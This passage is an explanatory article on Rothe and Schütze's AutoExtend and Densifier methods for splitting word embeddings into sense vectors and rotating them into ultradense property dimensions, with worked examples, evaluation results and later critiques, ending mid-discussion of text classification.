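# AutoExtend and Ultradense Word Embeddings: Rothe and Schütze on Splitting Word Vectors into Senses and Properties

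## Word vectors, word senses and the questions behind the two papers

AutoExtend and Densifier are methods for taking apart word embeddings. A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs. *AutoExtend* (2015), by Sascha Rothe and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich, splits the vector of an ambiguous word into one vector for each of its meanings. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), by Rothe, Sebastian Ebert and Schütze, introduces Densifier, which rotates the whole space of vectors so that one property, such as whether a word is positive or negative, is represented by one or a few of the numbers.

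Both methods start from already trained vectors and don't go back to the text. This is practical because good vectors need a very large corpus, and marking every word of such a corpus with its intended meaning would cost far too much. A method that works on finished vectors also benefits from any later improvement in training, since the user only has to swap the input file. The two papers are also a study of what word vectors contain. If a rotation alone can gather sentiment into one number, the sentiment was already in the vectors. The same inference is weaker for AutoExtend, because some of its output may come from the dictionary it also uses.

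Rothe was a doctoral student in Schütze's group. AutoExtend won the IBM Best Student Paper Award at ACL-IJCNLP 2015, a computational linguistics conference held in Beijing that July (LMU Munich, *Sascha Rothe receives IBM Best Student Paper Award*, 2015). IBM was the conference's best-paper sponsor, and the conference accepted 173 of 692 long submissions (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2015).

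### Word vectors as of 2015

The standard tool was word2vec, a program that Google released in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described its two training schemes in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the words around a gap to predict the missing word. Skip-gram does the reverse, predicting the neighbours from the word. In both schemes, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Few people had to train their own vectors, because Google's *word2vec* project page offered ready-made 300-dimensional vectors for 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Rothe and Schütze ran AutoExtend on these vectors, and the Densifier experiments on English news text also used them.

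The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Google's sample output, the closest words to "france" are "spain" at 0.68, "belgium" at 0.67 and "netherlands" at 0.65.

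These vectors became famous for the arithmetic they allow. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation such as male to female corresponds to a roughly constant offset between vectors. If the vector of "man" is subtracted from that of "king" and the vector of "woman" is added, the word with the highest cosine to the result is "queen". Rothe and Schütze interpret this as evidence that meanings add. They treat "king" as the sum of "man" and a gender-neutral ruler, so subtracting "man" leaves the ruler.

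The regularity is real but less exact than the example suggests. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig answered almost 40% of their grammatical analogy questions this way. On a larger test of 19,544 questions, Mikolov and colleagues reached 55% on questions of meaning and 59% on questions of grammar with skip-gram vectors. Guessing among the 82,000 words of that vocabulary would score close to zero, and even a synonym of the expected answer counts as a mistake. However, the search excludes the words in the question, which helps the method a good deal because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" may well be closer to "king" than to any other word.

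Adding two word vectors can also give meaningful results. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added "Vietnam" to "capital" and got "Hanoi" as the nearest neighbour; "Russian" plus "river" gave "Moscow" first and "Volga River" second. They explain this by the training objective, which relates the vectors to the logarithms of probabilities. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so the sum of two vectors behaves like a logical "and", favouring contexts that are likely for both words.

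### One vector for several meanings

Word2vec gives each spelling one vector, so the two meanings of "suit", a legal action and a set of clothes, share the same 300 numbers. The legal meaning dominates in the Google News vectors. The ordinary words that Rothe and Schütze list as nearest to "suit" are "lawsuit", "countersuit", "complaint" and "counterclaim", and none of them is a garment.

Schütze had used the same example seventeen years earlier, in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination* (1998). That paper built word vectors by counting how often a word occurred near particular other words, with one coordinate for each of those words. In an invented illustration, "judge" occurs 300 times near "legal" and 75 times near "clothes", so its vector is (300, 75). The vector for "robe" is (133, 200), and the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.74. The vector for "suit" lies between the two axes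 because it sums the counts from both of the word's senses.

To separate the senses of "suit", Schütze added up the vectors of the words surrounding each occurrence, which gave one vector per context, and then grouped these context vectors with a clustering algorithm. He used the centre of each group as the vector of a sense and assigned each new occurrence to the closest centre. In the best setting, this sorted 95% of the test occurrences correctly, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common sense. The test was fairly easy, since Schütze set the number of clusters in advance and left rare senses out of the scoring. He later received the 25-Year Test of Time Award of the Association for Computational Linguistics for this work.

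Two features of the 1998 method are relevant to AutoExtend. First, it needs the original text, which people who download finished vectors do not have. Second, its clusters are unlabeled, so the algorithm separates the uses of "suit" without identifying either group as the legal one. Schütze considered this an advantage because the method did not need a dictionary, but it also leaves the clusters of "suit" unconnected to those of "case", even where the two words mean the same thing.

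WordNet supplies names and connections. It is a hand-built dictionary database that groups English words by meaning and links the groups, for instance a general concept to a more specific one. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. "Lawsuit", "suit" and "case" form one synset. A lexeme is one word in one of its meanings, that is, the pairing of a word with a synset. In a grid with words down the side and synsets along the top, each lexeme is a filled cell:

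| Word | Synset: legal action | Synset: set of clothes | Synset: container |
|---|---|---|---|
| suit | suit (legal action) | suit (clothes) | |
| case | case (legal action) | | case (container) |
| lawsuit | lawsuit (legal action) | | |

The real grid is much larger. "Suit" alone has further entries for a playing card, a petition, a businessman and the verb meaning "to be acceptable". Rothe and Schütze counted 147,478 words, 117,791 synsets and 207,272 lexemes in WordNet. Only 54,570 of the words have a vector in the Google News set, but these have 106,167 lexemes, an average of nearly two meanings per word, so ambiguity is common among them. AutoExtend computes a vector for every synset and lexeme, assuming that a word's vector is the sum of its lexemes' vectors.

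This assumption is exactly true for count vectors, since the number of times "judge" occurs near "suit" is the number from legal uses plus the number from clothing uses. It is less certain for word2vec than the analogies suggest. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues explained their sums, such as "Russian" plus "river", in terms of contexts that fit both words at once. But an ambiguous word like "suit" occurs in legal contexts or in clothing contexts, and hardly ever in contexts that fit both, so the probabilities of its two senses should be added, whereas summing the vectors multiplies them. Rothe and Schütze defended the assumption as the simplest one available and pointed to the fact that counts add up. Experiments are needed to determine whether it holds well enough for word2vec.

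### Coordinates without meaning

Schütze's counted vectors were also easy to interpret. A high number on the "legal" axis meant that the word often appeared near "legal". In the same 1998 paper, Schütze also compressed the vectors to 100 dimensions with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the main directions of variation in a table of numbers. The axes then no longer corresponded to particular words, but the results improved. In one pair of settings, average accuracy over 20 test words rose from 72.1% to 84.1%.

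In word2vec the axes have no names to begin with, and the training objective shows why. Word2vec keeps two vectors for each word, an input vector v and an output vector v′. In the basic skip-gram model the probability of seeing word o near word i is

p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ_w exp(v′_w · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The vectors enter only through dot products, and the same is true of the cheaper objective, negative sampling, that word2vec can use in place of this formula. Now rotate every vector, input and output alike, by the same rotation. In symbols, multiply each one by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. Then

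(Qv′) · (Qv) = v′ᵀQᵀQv = v′ · v

Rotating all the vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the training score don't change either. This also holds for the bag-of-words model, because rotating the vectors rotates their average in the same way.

A set of word vectors and any rotated copy of it are therefore equally good solutions. A training run arrives at one of infinitely many such copies, depending on the random numbers it started with. Nothing in the objective makes coordinate 17 of one run match coordinate 17 of another, or match any concept, though it could by chance. All the copies share the same arrangement of words relative to one another: the distances, the angles and the directions in which words differ. Sentiment may well be one of those directions without lining up with any of the 300 axes.

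A two-dimensional example shows what Densifier does about this. Suppose "peace" sits at (3, 1), "war" at (1, 3) and the neutral word "meeting" at (3, 3). Neither coordinate indicates sentiment, because "meeting" has the same horizontal value as "peace" and the same vertical value as "war". Rotating the points 45 degrees anticlockwise about the origin moves "peace" to about (1.4, 2.8), "war" to (−1.4, 2.8) and "meeting" to (0, 4.2). The horizontal coordinate is now a sentiment scale, with the positive word on the right, the negative word on the left and the neutral word at zero. The rotation leaves the distance between "peace" and "war" at 2.8 and their cosine at 0.6.

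Such a turn is an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), which leaves all distances and angles unchanged. A subspace is a flat part of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The horizontal axis of the turned sheet is a one-dimensional subspace. A subspace's orthogonal complement consists of all the directions at right angles to it and holds whatever the subspace leaves out. On the sheet, the complement is only the vertical axis, but in a 300-dimensional space, the complement of a one-dimensional subspace has 299 dimensions. Rothe and colleagues chose orthogonal transformations because they reorder the information in the vectors without adding or removing any. Densifier uses a list of labelled words to learn a transformation that gathers the labelled property into a small subspace.

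AutoExtend, by contrast, keeps the original axes. Its lexeme and synset vectors are in the same space as the original word vectors, so the cosine between the word "lawsuit" and the clothing sense of "suit" can be computed just like the cosine between two words.

### Scoring by rank

Cosines and coordinates come in units of their own, while people rate similarity or sentiment on whatever scale a questionnaire gives them. Both papers therefore compare orderings. Spearman's ρ, which Rothe and Schütze used for word similarity, replaces each score by its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. With n items and no ties,

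ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's τ, which Rothe and colleagues used for Densifier's sentiment scores, looks at every pair of items. It takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, and unrelated lists score about 0.

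Suppose people rank four words from worst to best as "awful", "dull", "nice", "superb", and a method swaps the last two. Two words are each one rank out of place, which gives ρ = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means that the method orders 80% of the pairs correctly. τ is usually lower than ρ for the same two lists, so AutoExtend's similarity scores (ρ) and Densifier's sentiment scores (τ) are not on the same scale.

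## AutoExtend: a word's vector as the sum of its sense vectors

AutoExtend rests on two premises: a word's vector is the sum of its lexemes' vectors, and a synset's vector is the sum of its lexemes' vectors. Write wᵢ for the vector of word i, sⱼ for the vector of synset j, and lᵢⱼ for the lexeme that pairs them. Then

wᵢ = Σⱼ lᵢⱼ and sⱼ = Σᵢ lᵢⱼ

In the grid of words and synsets, the lexeme vectors in each row sum to a word's vector, and those in each column sum to a synset's vector. Only the word vectors are known at the start. Rothe and Schütze call the two equations "underspecified", since many sets of lexeme vectors satisfy them.

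### From words to synsets and back

Rothe and Schütze write each lexeme vector as a share of its word vector, lᵢⱼ = Eᵢⱼ wᵢ. Eᵢⱼ is a diagonal matrix, so it scales each coordinate of the word vector separately. If its 17th diagonal entry is 0.7, the lexeme gets 70% of the word's 17th coordinate. A word's shares must add up to 1 in every coordinate, though a single share may be negative.

The diagonal form makes the computation feasible. Unrestricted matrices for every pairing of word and synset would have about 10¹⁵ entries. Using diagonal matrices, and only for lexemes that exist, reduces this to on the order of 10 million. Each of the 300 coordinates can then be solved as a separate small problem.

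AutoExtend is an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into an intermediate code and learns to recover the input from that code. The input is the word vectors and the code is the synset vectors. The network encodes by splitting each word vector into lexeme vectors and adding up the lexeme vectors that belong to each synset. It decodes by splitting each synset vector into lexeme vectors with a second set of diagonal matrices, D, so that l̄ᵢⱼ = Dⱼᵢ sⱼ, and adding up the lexeme vectors that belong to each word, w̄ᵢ = Σⱼ l̄ᵢⱼ.

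Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

- reconstruction, with weight α: the difference between the decoded word w̄ᵢ and the original wᵢ
- lexeme agreement, with weight β: the difference between the encoder's lexeme lᵢⱼ and the decoder's l̄ᵢⱼ
- similarity, with weight 1 − α − β: the difference between the vectors of two synsets that WordNet links

Rothe and Schütze added the similarity term because many synsets contain only one word and so share no lexemes with other words. About three quarters of the roughly 129,000 links connect a concept to a more general one. Antonyms also count as similar, because opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. Each half of the network produces a vector for each lexeme, and Rothe and Schütze average the two.

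### One coordinate in numbers

In a hypothetical example with one coordinate, "suit" has the value 0.6, "lawsuit" 0.5 and "case" 0.9. The encoder splits "suit" into 0.4 for the legal sense and 0.2 for the clothing sense, and "case" into 0.3 for the legal sense and 0.6 for the container sense. "Lawsuit" has only the legal sense, which gets the full 0.5. The value of the legal synset is then 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2.

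In the decoder, each share in D is the lexeme's value divided by the synset's value. "Suit" gets 0.4/1.2, or a third, of the legal synset. A third of 1.2 is 0.4, and adding the 0.2 from the clothes synset gives 0.6, the original value. The decoder also recovers the other two words' values exactly.

Now split "suit" differently, with 0.1 for the legal sense and 0.5 for the clothes. The legal synset falls to 0.9, and the same recipe for D works again:

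| Lexeme in the legal synset | Value, legal-heavy split | Share in D | Value, clothes-heavy split | Share in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suit | 0.4 | 4/12 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| lawsuit | 0.5 | 5/12 | 0.5 | 5/9 |
| case | 0.3 | 3/12 | 0.3 | 3/9 |
| Synset total | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

"Suit" decodes to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Reconstruction and lexeme agreement are perfect under either split, because the decoder returns exactly the lexemes the encoder produced.

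Whatever the numbers, if the parts of a split add up to the word, dividing each lexeme by its synset gives a D that brings both errors to zero, unless a synset's coordinate is exactly zero. Rothe and Schütze do not make this argument, but it follows from their equations. A word with k senses leaves k − 1 numbers free in each coordinate. Across the 54,570 words and 106,167 lexemes that have vectors, there are 51,597 free numbers per coordinate.

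The similarity term can favor one of these splits over another. Suppose WordNet links the clothes synset to "garment", which sits at 0.2. The legal-heavy split then has no penalty on that link, while the clothes-heavy split has a penalty of (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Where WordNet's links don't determine the split, it depends on the starting values and the course of training.

Rothe and Schütze found that the weights of the three terms matter and that different weights work best for different tasks. If the shares always added up to 1, any positive weights would give the same best solution, the one with the lowest similarity error. The weights probably matter because of the training procedure. The program runs 1,000 steps of gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that lower the error), and it rescales the shares to add up to 1 only while the total error keeps falling. After that, the shares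 can drift, and lowering one term can raise another.

### The 2015 tests

Rothe and Schütze tested word sense disambiguation on Senseval-2 and Senseval-3, two public competitions that supplied hand-labelled sentences for 139 and 57 ambiguous words, respectively. They started from IMS ("It Makes Sense"), a 2010 system that trains a separate linear classifier for each word, using its neighbouring words, their parts of speech and common word combinations as features. They then added features based on AutoExtend's synset vectors. To compute these, they summed the word2vec vectors of the words in the sentence into a context vector c and multiplied it, coordinate by coordinate, with the vector of each candidate synset. As a control, they used naive synset vectors, each the sum of the full word vectors of the synset's members.

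A year later, Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2016), in *Embeddings for Word Sense Disambiguation*, added word vectors made without a dictionary to IMS. They averaged the vectors of the ten words on each side, weighting the nearest words ten times as much as the farthest.

| System (accuracy or F1, %) | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent sense | 47.6 | 55.2 |
| IMS | 65.2 | 72.3 |
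| IMS + naive synset sums | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| IMS + AutoExtend synsets | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| IMS + plain word2vec (Iacobacci and colleagues) | 69.9 | 75.2 |

AutoExtend gained 1.3 points on each test, about 50 more correct answers out of roughly 4,000. The gain over IMS is significant only at the 10% level, in a one-tailed test. The naive sums lowered accuracy, which Rothe and Schütze took as a sign that the improvement did not come from word2vec alone. The results of Iacobacci and colleagues cast doubt on that, because a better summary of the context helped more than sense vectors did. The comparison is not exact, since they used different word vectors, trained on Wikipedia.

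There is also an algebraic reason to expect this. Within the classifier for "suit", the synset vectors are the same in every sentence, and only c changes. A linear classifier with coefficients a computes

Σⱼ Σ_d aⱼ_d c_d sⱼ_d = Σ_d c_d (Σⱼ aⱼ_d sⱼ_d)

where d runs over the coordinates and j over the candidate synsets. The bracket is one number per coordinate, and the classifier could have learned such a number from c alone. The synset vectors therefore only rescale the context vector. That can still change accuracy, because this type of classifier penalises large coefficients, so features on a larger scale have more influence. The naive sums may have done badly partly because they are longer (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.0 in the example, against 1.2). The Senseval gain is thus weak evidence that the synset vectors represent senses well.

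The similarity test uses the vectors more directly. In Stanford's Contextual Word Similarity set (SCWS), people rated how similar two words are, each shown in a passage of text, and each pair's score is the average of ten ratings. For each word, the program averages the lexeme vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the context, and then compares the two averages. AutoExtend's lexemes reached a Spearman correlation (ρ times 100) of 69.8 with these ratings, significantly higher than the 66.6 of the original word2vec vectors but not significantly higher than the 69.3 of the best rival method.

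Most of the improvement over word2vec, however, came without choosing the right sense. The lexemes scored 68.9 with all senses weighted equally and the context ignored. The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) cites later work by Dubossarsky and colleagues suggesting that such context-free gains may be artefacts, for example of sub-sampling, rather than the result of better modelling of meaning.

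### Names, German and translation

Rothe and Schütze published a longer version in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in September 2017, with two more resources. One was Freebase, a large database of people, places and other entities. Each entity takes the place of a synset, and each of its names that of a lexeme. They tested AutoExtend on entity linking, deciding which entity a name in a text refers to, using 50 ambiguous names with 200 test examples each. AutoExtend raised the accuracy of IMS from 61.7% to 65.4%, but naive sums already reached 64.9%, so the dictionary-based splitting added only 0.5 percentage points.

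Rothe and Schütze used GermaNet, the German counterpart of WordNet, to test whether a program could tell if a German and an English synset mean the same thing. They learned a linear map between the two vector spaces from 9,684 translated words, then judged 1,000 true and 1,000 false synset pairs. Accuracy was 87.0% with AutoExtend synset vectors and 82.6% with naive sums. The same test on single words gave 94.3%, which they treat as an upper bound. This is the best evidence in either paper for the synset vectors, since the test doesn't use a classifier.

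Surprisingly, though, tuning on separate data for this task gave α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and no weight for similarity. By the derivation above, nothing in the objective then determines how a word splits, so the good result must come from the starting values and the path of training. The article specifies only that the initial shares add up to 1. If these shares were equal, "lawsuit" would contribute its whole vector to the legal synset and "suit", with its many senses, only a small part. A naive sum counts both in full, and this difference could explain some of the 4.4 points.

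Adding the decoder's lexemes together also gives a new vector for each word. On English similarity tests, these vectors scored slightly but not significantly better than the originals. German scores rose much more, from 39.1 to 57.1 on one set of word pairs and from 23.0 to 34.3 on another. The German vectors were trained on 500 million words of Wikipedia and the English ones on 100 billion words of news, so Rothe and Schütze conclude that the method is especially useful for weaker vectors.

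### Do the premises hold?

The 2017 article reports a direct test of whether a word's lexeme vectors add up to the word's vector, as their definition requires. If they did, summing the encoder's lexemes would return the original vector and leave every score unchanged. The re-summed vectors did worse on seven of nine similarity sets, so the trained lexemes do not meet this requirement. On MEN, the largest set, the correlation fell from 77.0 to 67.5.

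Rothe and Schütze give practical reasons for letting the shares depart from the premise, mainly that many WordNet words have no word2vec vector. More than a third of WordNet's synsets have no member with a vector, and others have vectors for only some of their members. The departure shows that the program could not keep to the premise while lowering its other errors. The method can't test whether word2vec vectors are sums of sense vectors, because it assumes they are and has no independent sense vectors for comparison.

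Another problem is that AutoExtend's diagonal matrices split words axis by axis, but word2vec's axes are arbitrary, since any rotated copy of the vectors is equally good. Suppose the legal sense of "suit" should be at +0.5 on some axis and the clothes sense at −0.5. The word is then at 0, and no diagonal matrix can recover the two senses because every share of 0 is 0. In a rotated copy, the same direction would be spread over several axes, where "suit" would generally not be zero, so the split would be possible.

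Word vectors rarely have coordinates that are exactly zero, so large enough weights could in principle produce almost any sense vector. But Rothe and Schütze report that all learned weights lay between −2 and 2, so a sense can have a large value only on axes where its word has a fairly large one. Which axes those are depends on word2vec's random initialization. They defend the restriction on the grounds that it makes the computation feasible and that treating coordinates separately is common practice. They don't report running AutoExtend on a rotated copy of the word vectors, which would have measured the effect.

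They do argue for additive links over the main alternative, retrofitting. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues introduced that method in 2015. It also adjusts finished vectors with a dictionary, but only by pulling related words together. For original vectors wᵢ it finds new vectors qᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ aᵢ |qᵢ − wᵢ|² + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|²

where the second sum runs over linked pairs and the constants a and b set the balance between staying put and moving closer. Each word still has one vector. Sujay Jauhar and colleagues extended retrofitting to senses by treating the link between a word and its sense as one more similarity. In the 2017 article, Rothe and Schütze quote a score of 0.42 on SCWS for the result, below the vectors it started from, and conclude that addition is the better model of how words relate to senses.

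A stronger similarity-based method, published the year before, weakens that conclusion. *De-Conflated Semantic Representations* (Pilehvar and Collier, 2016) presented DeConf, which follows WordNet's links from each sense to find the most closely related words, such as "finger", "toe" and "thumb" for the anatomical sense of "digit". Each sense vector is a weighted average of the vectors for the original word and about 25 of these neighbours, with no requirement that the senses sum to the word. Starting from the same Google News vectors, DeConf scored 71.5 on SCWS, against 69.8 for AutoExtend in 2015 and 70.2 in 2017. Pilehvar and Collier also list Jauhar's work at 58.7 on that test rather than 42, which is still below plain word vectors. The margins between DeConf and AutoExtend are small and reported without a significance test, but they give no reason to prefer addition.

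### Independent comparisons

Pilehvar and Collier also compared a single sense with a word, on 474 pairs. AutoExtend's best correlation was 34.9, below DeConf's 39.3 but well above the 26.7 and 24.2 of two other sets of sense vectors. Pilehvar and Collier found that AutoExtend had no vector for around 35% of synsets. Rothe and Schütze had expected the similarity links to supply vectors for synsets whose words are all missing, but judging by this figure, the links mostly did not.

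Mancini, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Words and Senses Together via Joint Knowledge-Enhanced Training*, found a more basic weakness. Rothe and Schütze had explained that a word's more common senses should get longer vectors and so contribute more to the sum. The word's vector should then lie closest to that of its most common sense. Mancini and colleagues ran the AutoExtend code on new word2vec vectors and picked, for each word, the sense whose vector had the highest cosine with the word's. This was right 17.6% of the time on one disambiguation set and 31.0% on another, below the 24.8% and 34.9% from picking a sense at random. Their own method, SW2V, which learns word and sense vectors together from text, reached 39.9% and 54.0%, with the help of a much larger dictionary.

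The reason seems to be that AutoExtend's sense vectors stayed close to the word they came from. This could easily happen when each sense begins as a share of the word's vector and the training objective does little to separate them. AutoExtend's neighbours for the military sense of "company" were other senses of "company", followed by "firm" and "business", while SW2V's were "battalion", "regiment" and "platoon". Not every sense had this problem, since Rothe and Schütze's list for the clothing synset of "suit" contains "garment", "dress" and "trousers". Mancini and colleagues found that AutoExtend did about as well as retrofitting and SW2V on ordinary word similarity.

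### From sense vectors to vectors in context

Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar place AutoExtend among the methods that derive sense vectors from trained word vectors and a dictionary, along with DeConf and Jauhar's work. Richard Johansson and Luis Nieto Piña had a very similar idea in the same year. They treated an ambiguous word's vector as a combination of its sense vectors, and kept each sense close to its neighbours in a Swedish dictionary network. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2016) also treats a word's vector as a sum of sense vectors, but recovers the senses by sparse coding, without a dictionary.

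With all these methods, a program that reads "he wore a suit" must decide which sense of "suit" is meant before it can look up the right vector, which is the hard part. The survey found that sense vectors had brought little benefit in larger systems such as text classifiers. By 2018 researchers were turning to contextualised embeddings, such as ELMo's, in which a network reads the whole sentence and computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. "Suit" then gets different vectors in a sentence about a courtroom and one about a tailor's shop, and no one has to list its senses in advance.

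Disambiguation has improved a lot since then. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, report that specialised systems scored about 79 to 83% for years on the standard test, which covers all the ambiguous words in a text. The best large language model now scores 95.6% on a corrected version of the test. The model is given the sentence and WordNet's list of senses for the word, and picks one. These figures are not comparable with the Senseval scores above, which cover only selected words.

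Philippov and colleagues still do not consider the task solved, partly because the dictionary's distinctions are too fine. When three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items, all three chose the same sense for only 124. Language models also persistently fail on rare senses, according to a 2026 overview by Roberto Navigli that *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises.

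Sense vectors are still used in one kind of system, the bi-encoder. It computes one vector for the word in its sentence and one for each candidate sense from its dictionary definition, then picks the sense whose vector is closest to the word's. Philippov and colleagues trained a small bi-encoder on labels that large language models had corrected. It scores 90.5% on the same test, and labelling a million words with it costs about 13 cents.

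## Densifier: gathering one property into a few dimensions

Densifier needs only a list of words labelled for one property, whereas AutoExtend needs a dictionary of senses. Rothe and colleagues hypothesize that the information useful for any given task lies in a very small part of the embedding space, which they call an ultradense subspace. A program that judges the sentiment of tweets, for example, has little need for the parts of a word vector that reflect topic or grammar. Those parts slow the program down, and with few training examples it may learn accidental patterns from them.

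### Learning the rotation

The user supplies words labelled +1 or −1, for instance positive and negative words. Densifier looks for an orthogonal matrix Q that separates the two groups in a few chosen dimensions. Write P for the matrix that keeps those dimensions and drops the rest, so that a word w with vector e_w gets the short vector u_w = PQe_w. Training minimises

(1 − α) Σ_same |u_v − u_w| − α Σ_different |u_v − u_w|

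where the first sum runs over pairs of words with the same label and the second over pairs with different labels. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Training thus pulls words with the same label together and pushes words with different labels apart, and it ignores what happens in the other dimensions. Even a short list yields many pairs: 39 positive and 38 negative words give 1,482 pairs with different labels.

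If Q could be any matrix, this problem would have no solution. Once the formula's value is below zero, doubling every entry of Q doubles all the distances and lowers the value further, so it can fall without limit. An orthogonal Q prevents this because it can't stretch the vectors, and the rotated vectors remain just as good for other tasks. Rothe and colleagues contrast this with retrofitting, which makes vectors better at word similarity but worse at other tasks, such as detecting syntactic relations.

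Densifier learns Q by gradient descent, but each step usually leaves Q no longer orthogonal. To restore orthogonality, Densifier uses singular value decomposition to write the new matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix S contains the amounts of stretching. It then replaces these amounts with 1, which gives UVᵀ, the closest orthogonal matrix. The first steps are so large that Q changes more or less at random, but each step is 1% smaller than the one before. The error typically stays flat at first, drops steeply over about 50 steps and then levels off. Training took less than five minutes in every experiment.

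One rotation can gather several properties into separate dimensions. For English news, Rothe and colleagues reserved dimension 1 for sentiment, dimension 11 for concreteness and dimension 21 for word frequency. The choice of dimension numbers is arbitrary. Rothe and colleagues assume that the properties are uncorrelated, but acknowledge that this may not hold for other properties.

### Four words in two dimensions

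Suppose two positive words have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and two negative words have the vectors (0, −2) and (−2, 0). On the horizontal axis, the positive words score 2 and 0 and the negative words score 0 and −2, so a positive and a negative word tie at zero. The same happens on the vertical axis. But along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, both positive words score √2, about 1.41, and both negative words score −√2.

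The diagonal is also the best direction by Densifier's objective. On either original axis, words with different labels are 2 apart on average, and so are words with the same label. On the diagonal, the average distance is 2.83 between words with different labels and 0 between words with the same label.

The other row of Q must be perpendicular to the diagonal, for example (−1, 1)/√2. In that dimension the two positive words are at −√2 and √2, so everything that distinguishes them is in the orthogonal complement. The two rotated coordinates together contain all the original information, but the sentiment coordinate alone puts both positive words at the same point.

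### DensRay, the exact solution

*Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (Dufter and Schütze, 2019) removes the need for gradient descent by replacing the distances in the objective with squared distances. The resulting method is called DensRay. Let q be a unit vector in the direction we want to find, and d the difference between two word vectors. The squared distance between the words along q is (qᵀd)², which equals qᵀ(ddᵀ)q. We can therefore combine all the pairs into one matrix A, the average of ddᵀ over pairs with different labels minus its average over pairs with the same label. DensRay then finds the q that maximises qᵀAq.

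By a standard result of linear algebra, the best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvectors with the next-largest eigenvalues give the second-best dimension, the third-best and so on, all at right angles to each other.

In the example, the differences between words with different labels are (2, 2) twice, (4, 0) and (0, 4). Words with the same label differ by (2, −2) in both cases. The averages give

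A = [[6, 2], [2, 6]] − [[4, −4], [−4, 4]] = [[2, 6], [6, 2]]

Multiplying A by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so this direction has eigenvalue 8. Multiplying A by (1, −1) gives (−4, 4), so that direction has eigenvalue −4. The top eigenvector is therefore (1, 1)/√2, the same diagonal as before.

A little more algebra, which Dufter and Schütze do not spell out, shows how simple this solution is. Suppose each class has m words. Let δ be the average positive vector minus the average negative vector, and let C₊ and C₋ be the covariance matrices, which describe how the words of each class scatter around their average. Then

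A = δδᵀ − (C₊ + C₋)/(m − 1)

With hundreds of words in each class, the second term becomes very small, and the best direction is almost exactly the line from the average negative word to the average positive word. The penalty on distances within a class nearly disappears because scatter within the classes also increases the distances between them, and the two effects cancel. This holds for classes of equal size and equal weights. Setting α below one half, as Rothe and colleagues did for Twitter, restores some of the penalty.

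### Scoring a vocabulary

The main use of a one-dimensional subspace is lexicon induction. Densifier learns the direction from the labelled words and gives every word in the vocabulary a score, which produces lexicons of up to 3 million words. The scores are graded, even though the labels are only positive or negative. The ten most positive entries for Twitter include "#blessed" and "#happy", although the training list contained no hashtags.

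In Task 10E of SemEval-2015, a public competition, systems scored the sentiment of 1,315 words and phrases. Densifier reached a Kendall's τ of 0.654, against 0.626 for the winning system. When trained on only 77 clearly positive or negative words from the competition's trial data, it reached 0.627. The winner used different word vectors, so these results don't show which method would do better with the same vectors.

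On English news, τ was 0.622 for sentiment. The test list labels words only as positive or negative, so even a perfect method could not exceed about 0.71. A τ of 0.622 means that at least 94% of the positive-negative pairs were in the right order.

Results for frequency were much worse, with τ between 0.34 and 0.46 across languages. Rothe and colleagues suggest that this is because word2vec learns from contexts, and rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones. The test was also hard because the training labels contrasted the 2,000 most frequent words with words around rank 21,000, while the test required the exact order of words within the top 5,000.

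### How much a few dimensions keep

Rothe and colleagues also varied the size of the subspace and found that one dimension predicted sentiment about as well as many. They concluded that a single dimension is enough for sentiment lexicons. But they trained a linear formula to combine several dimensions into one score, and any such formula is equivalent to a single direction in the original space. Some single dimension must therefore do as well as any larger subspace on this test. The experiment shows that Densifier finds a good one, but it doesn't show whether the vectors hold sentiment information that no linear score can use.

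Training smaller vectors from the start is no substitute. Word2vec vectors with 60 dimensions gave a τ of 0.568 on Twitter, compared with 0.661 for 400 dimensions.

Rothe and colleagues also ran a harder test, classifying whole texts. They trained a neural network to label tweets and Czech film reviews as positive, negative or neutral, using either the original vectors or the ones Densifier produced. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

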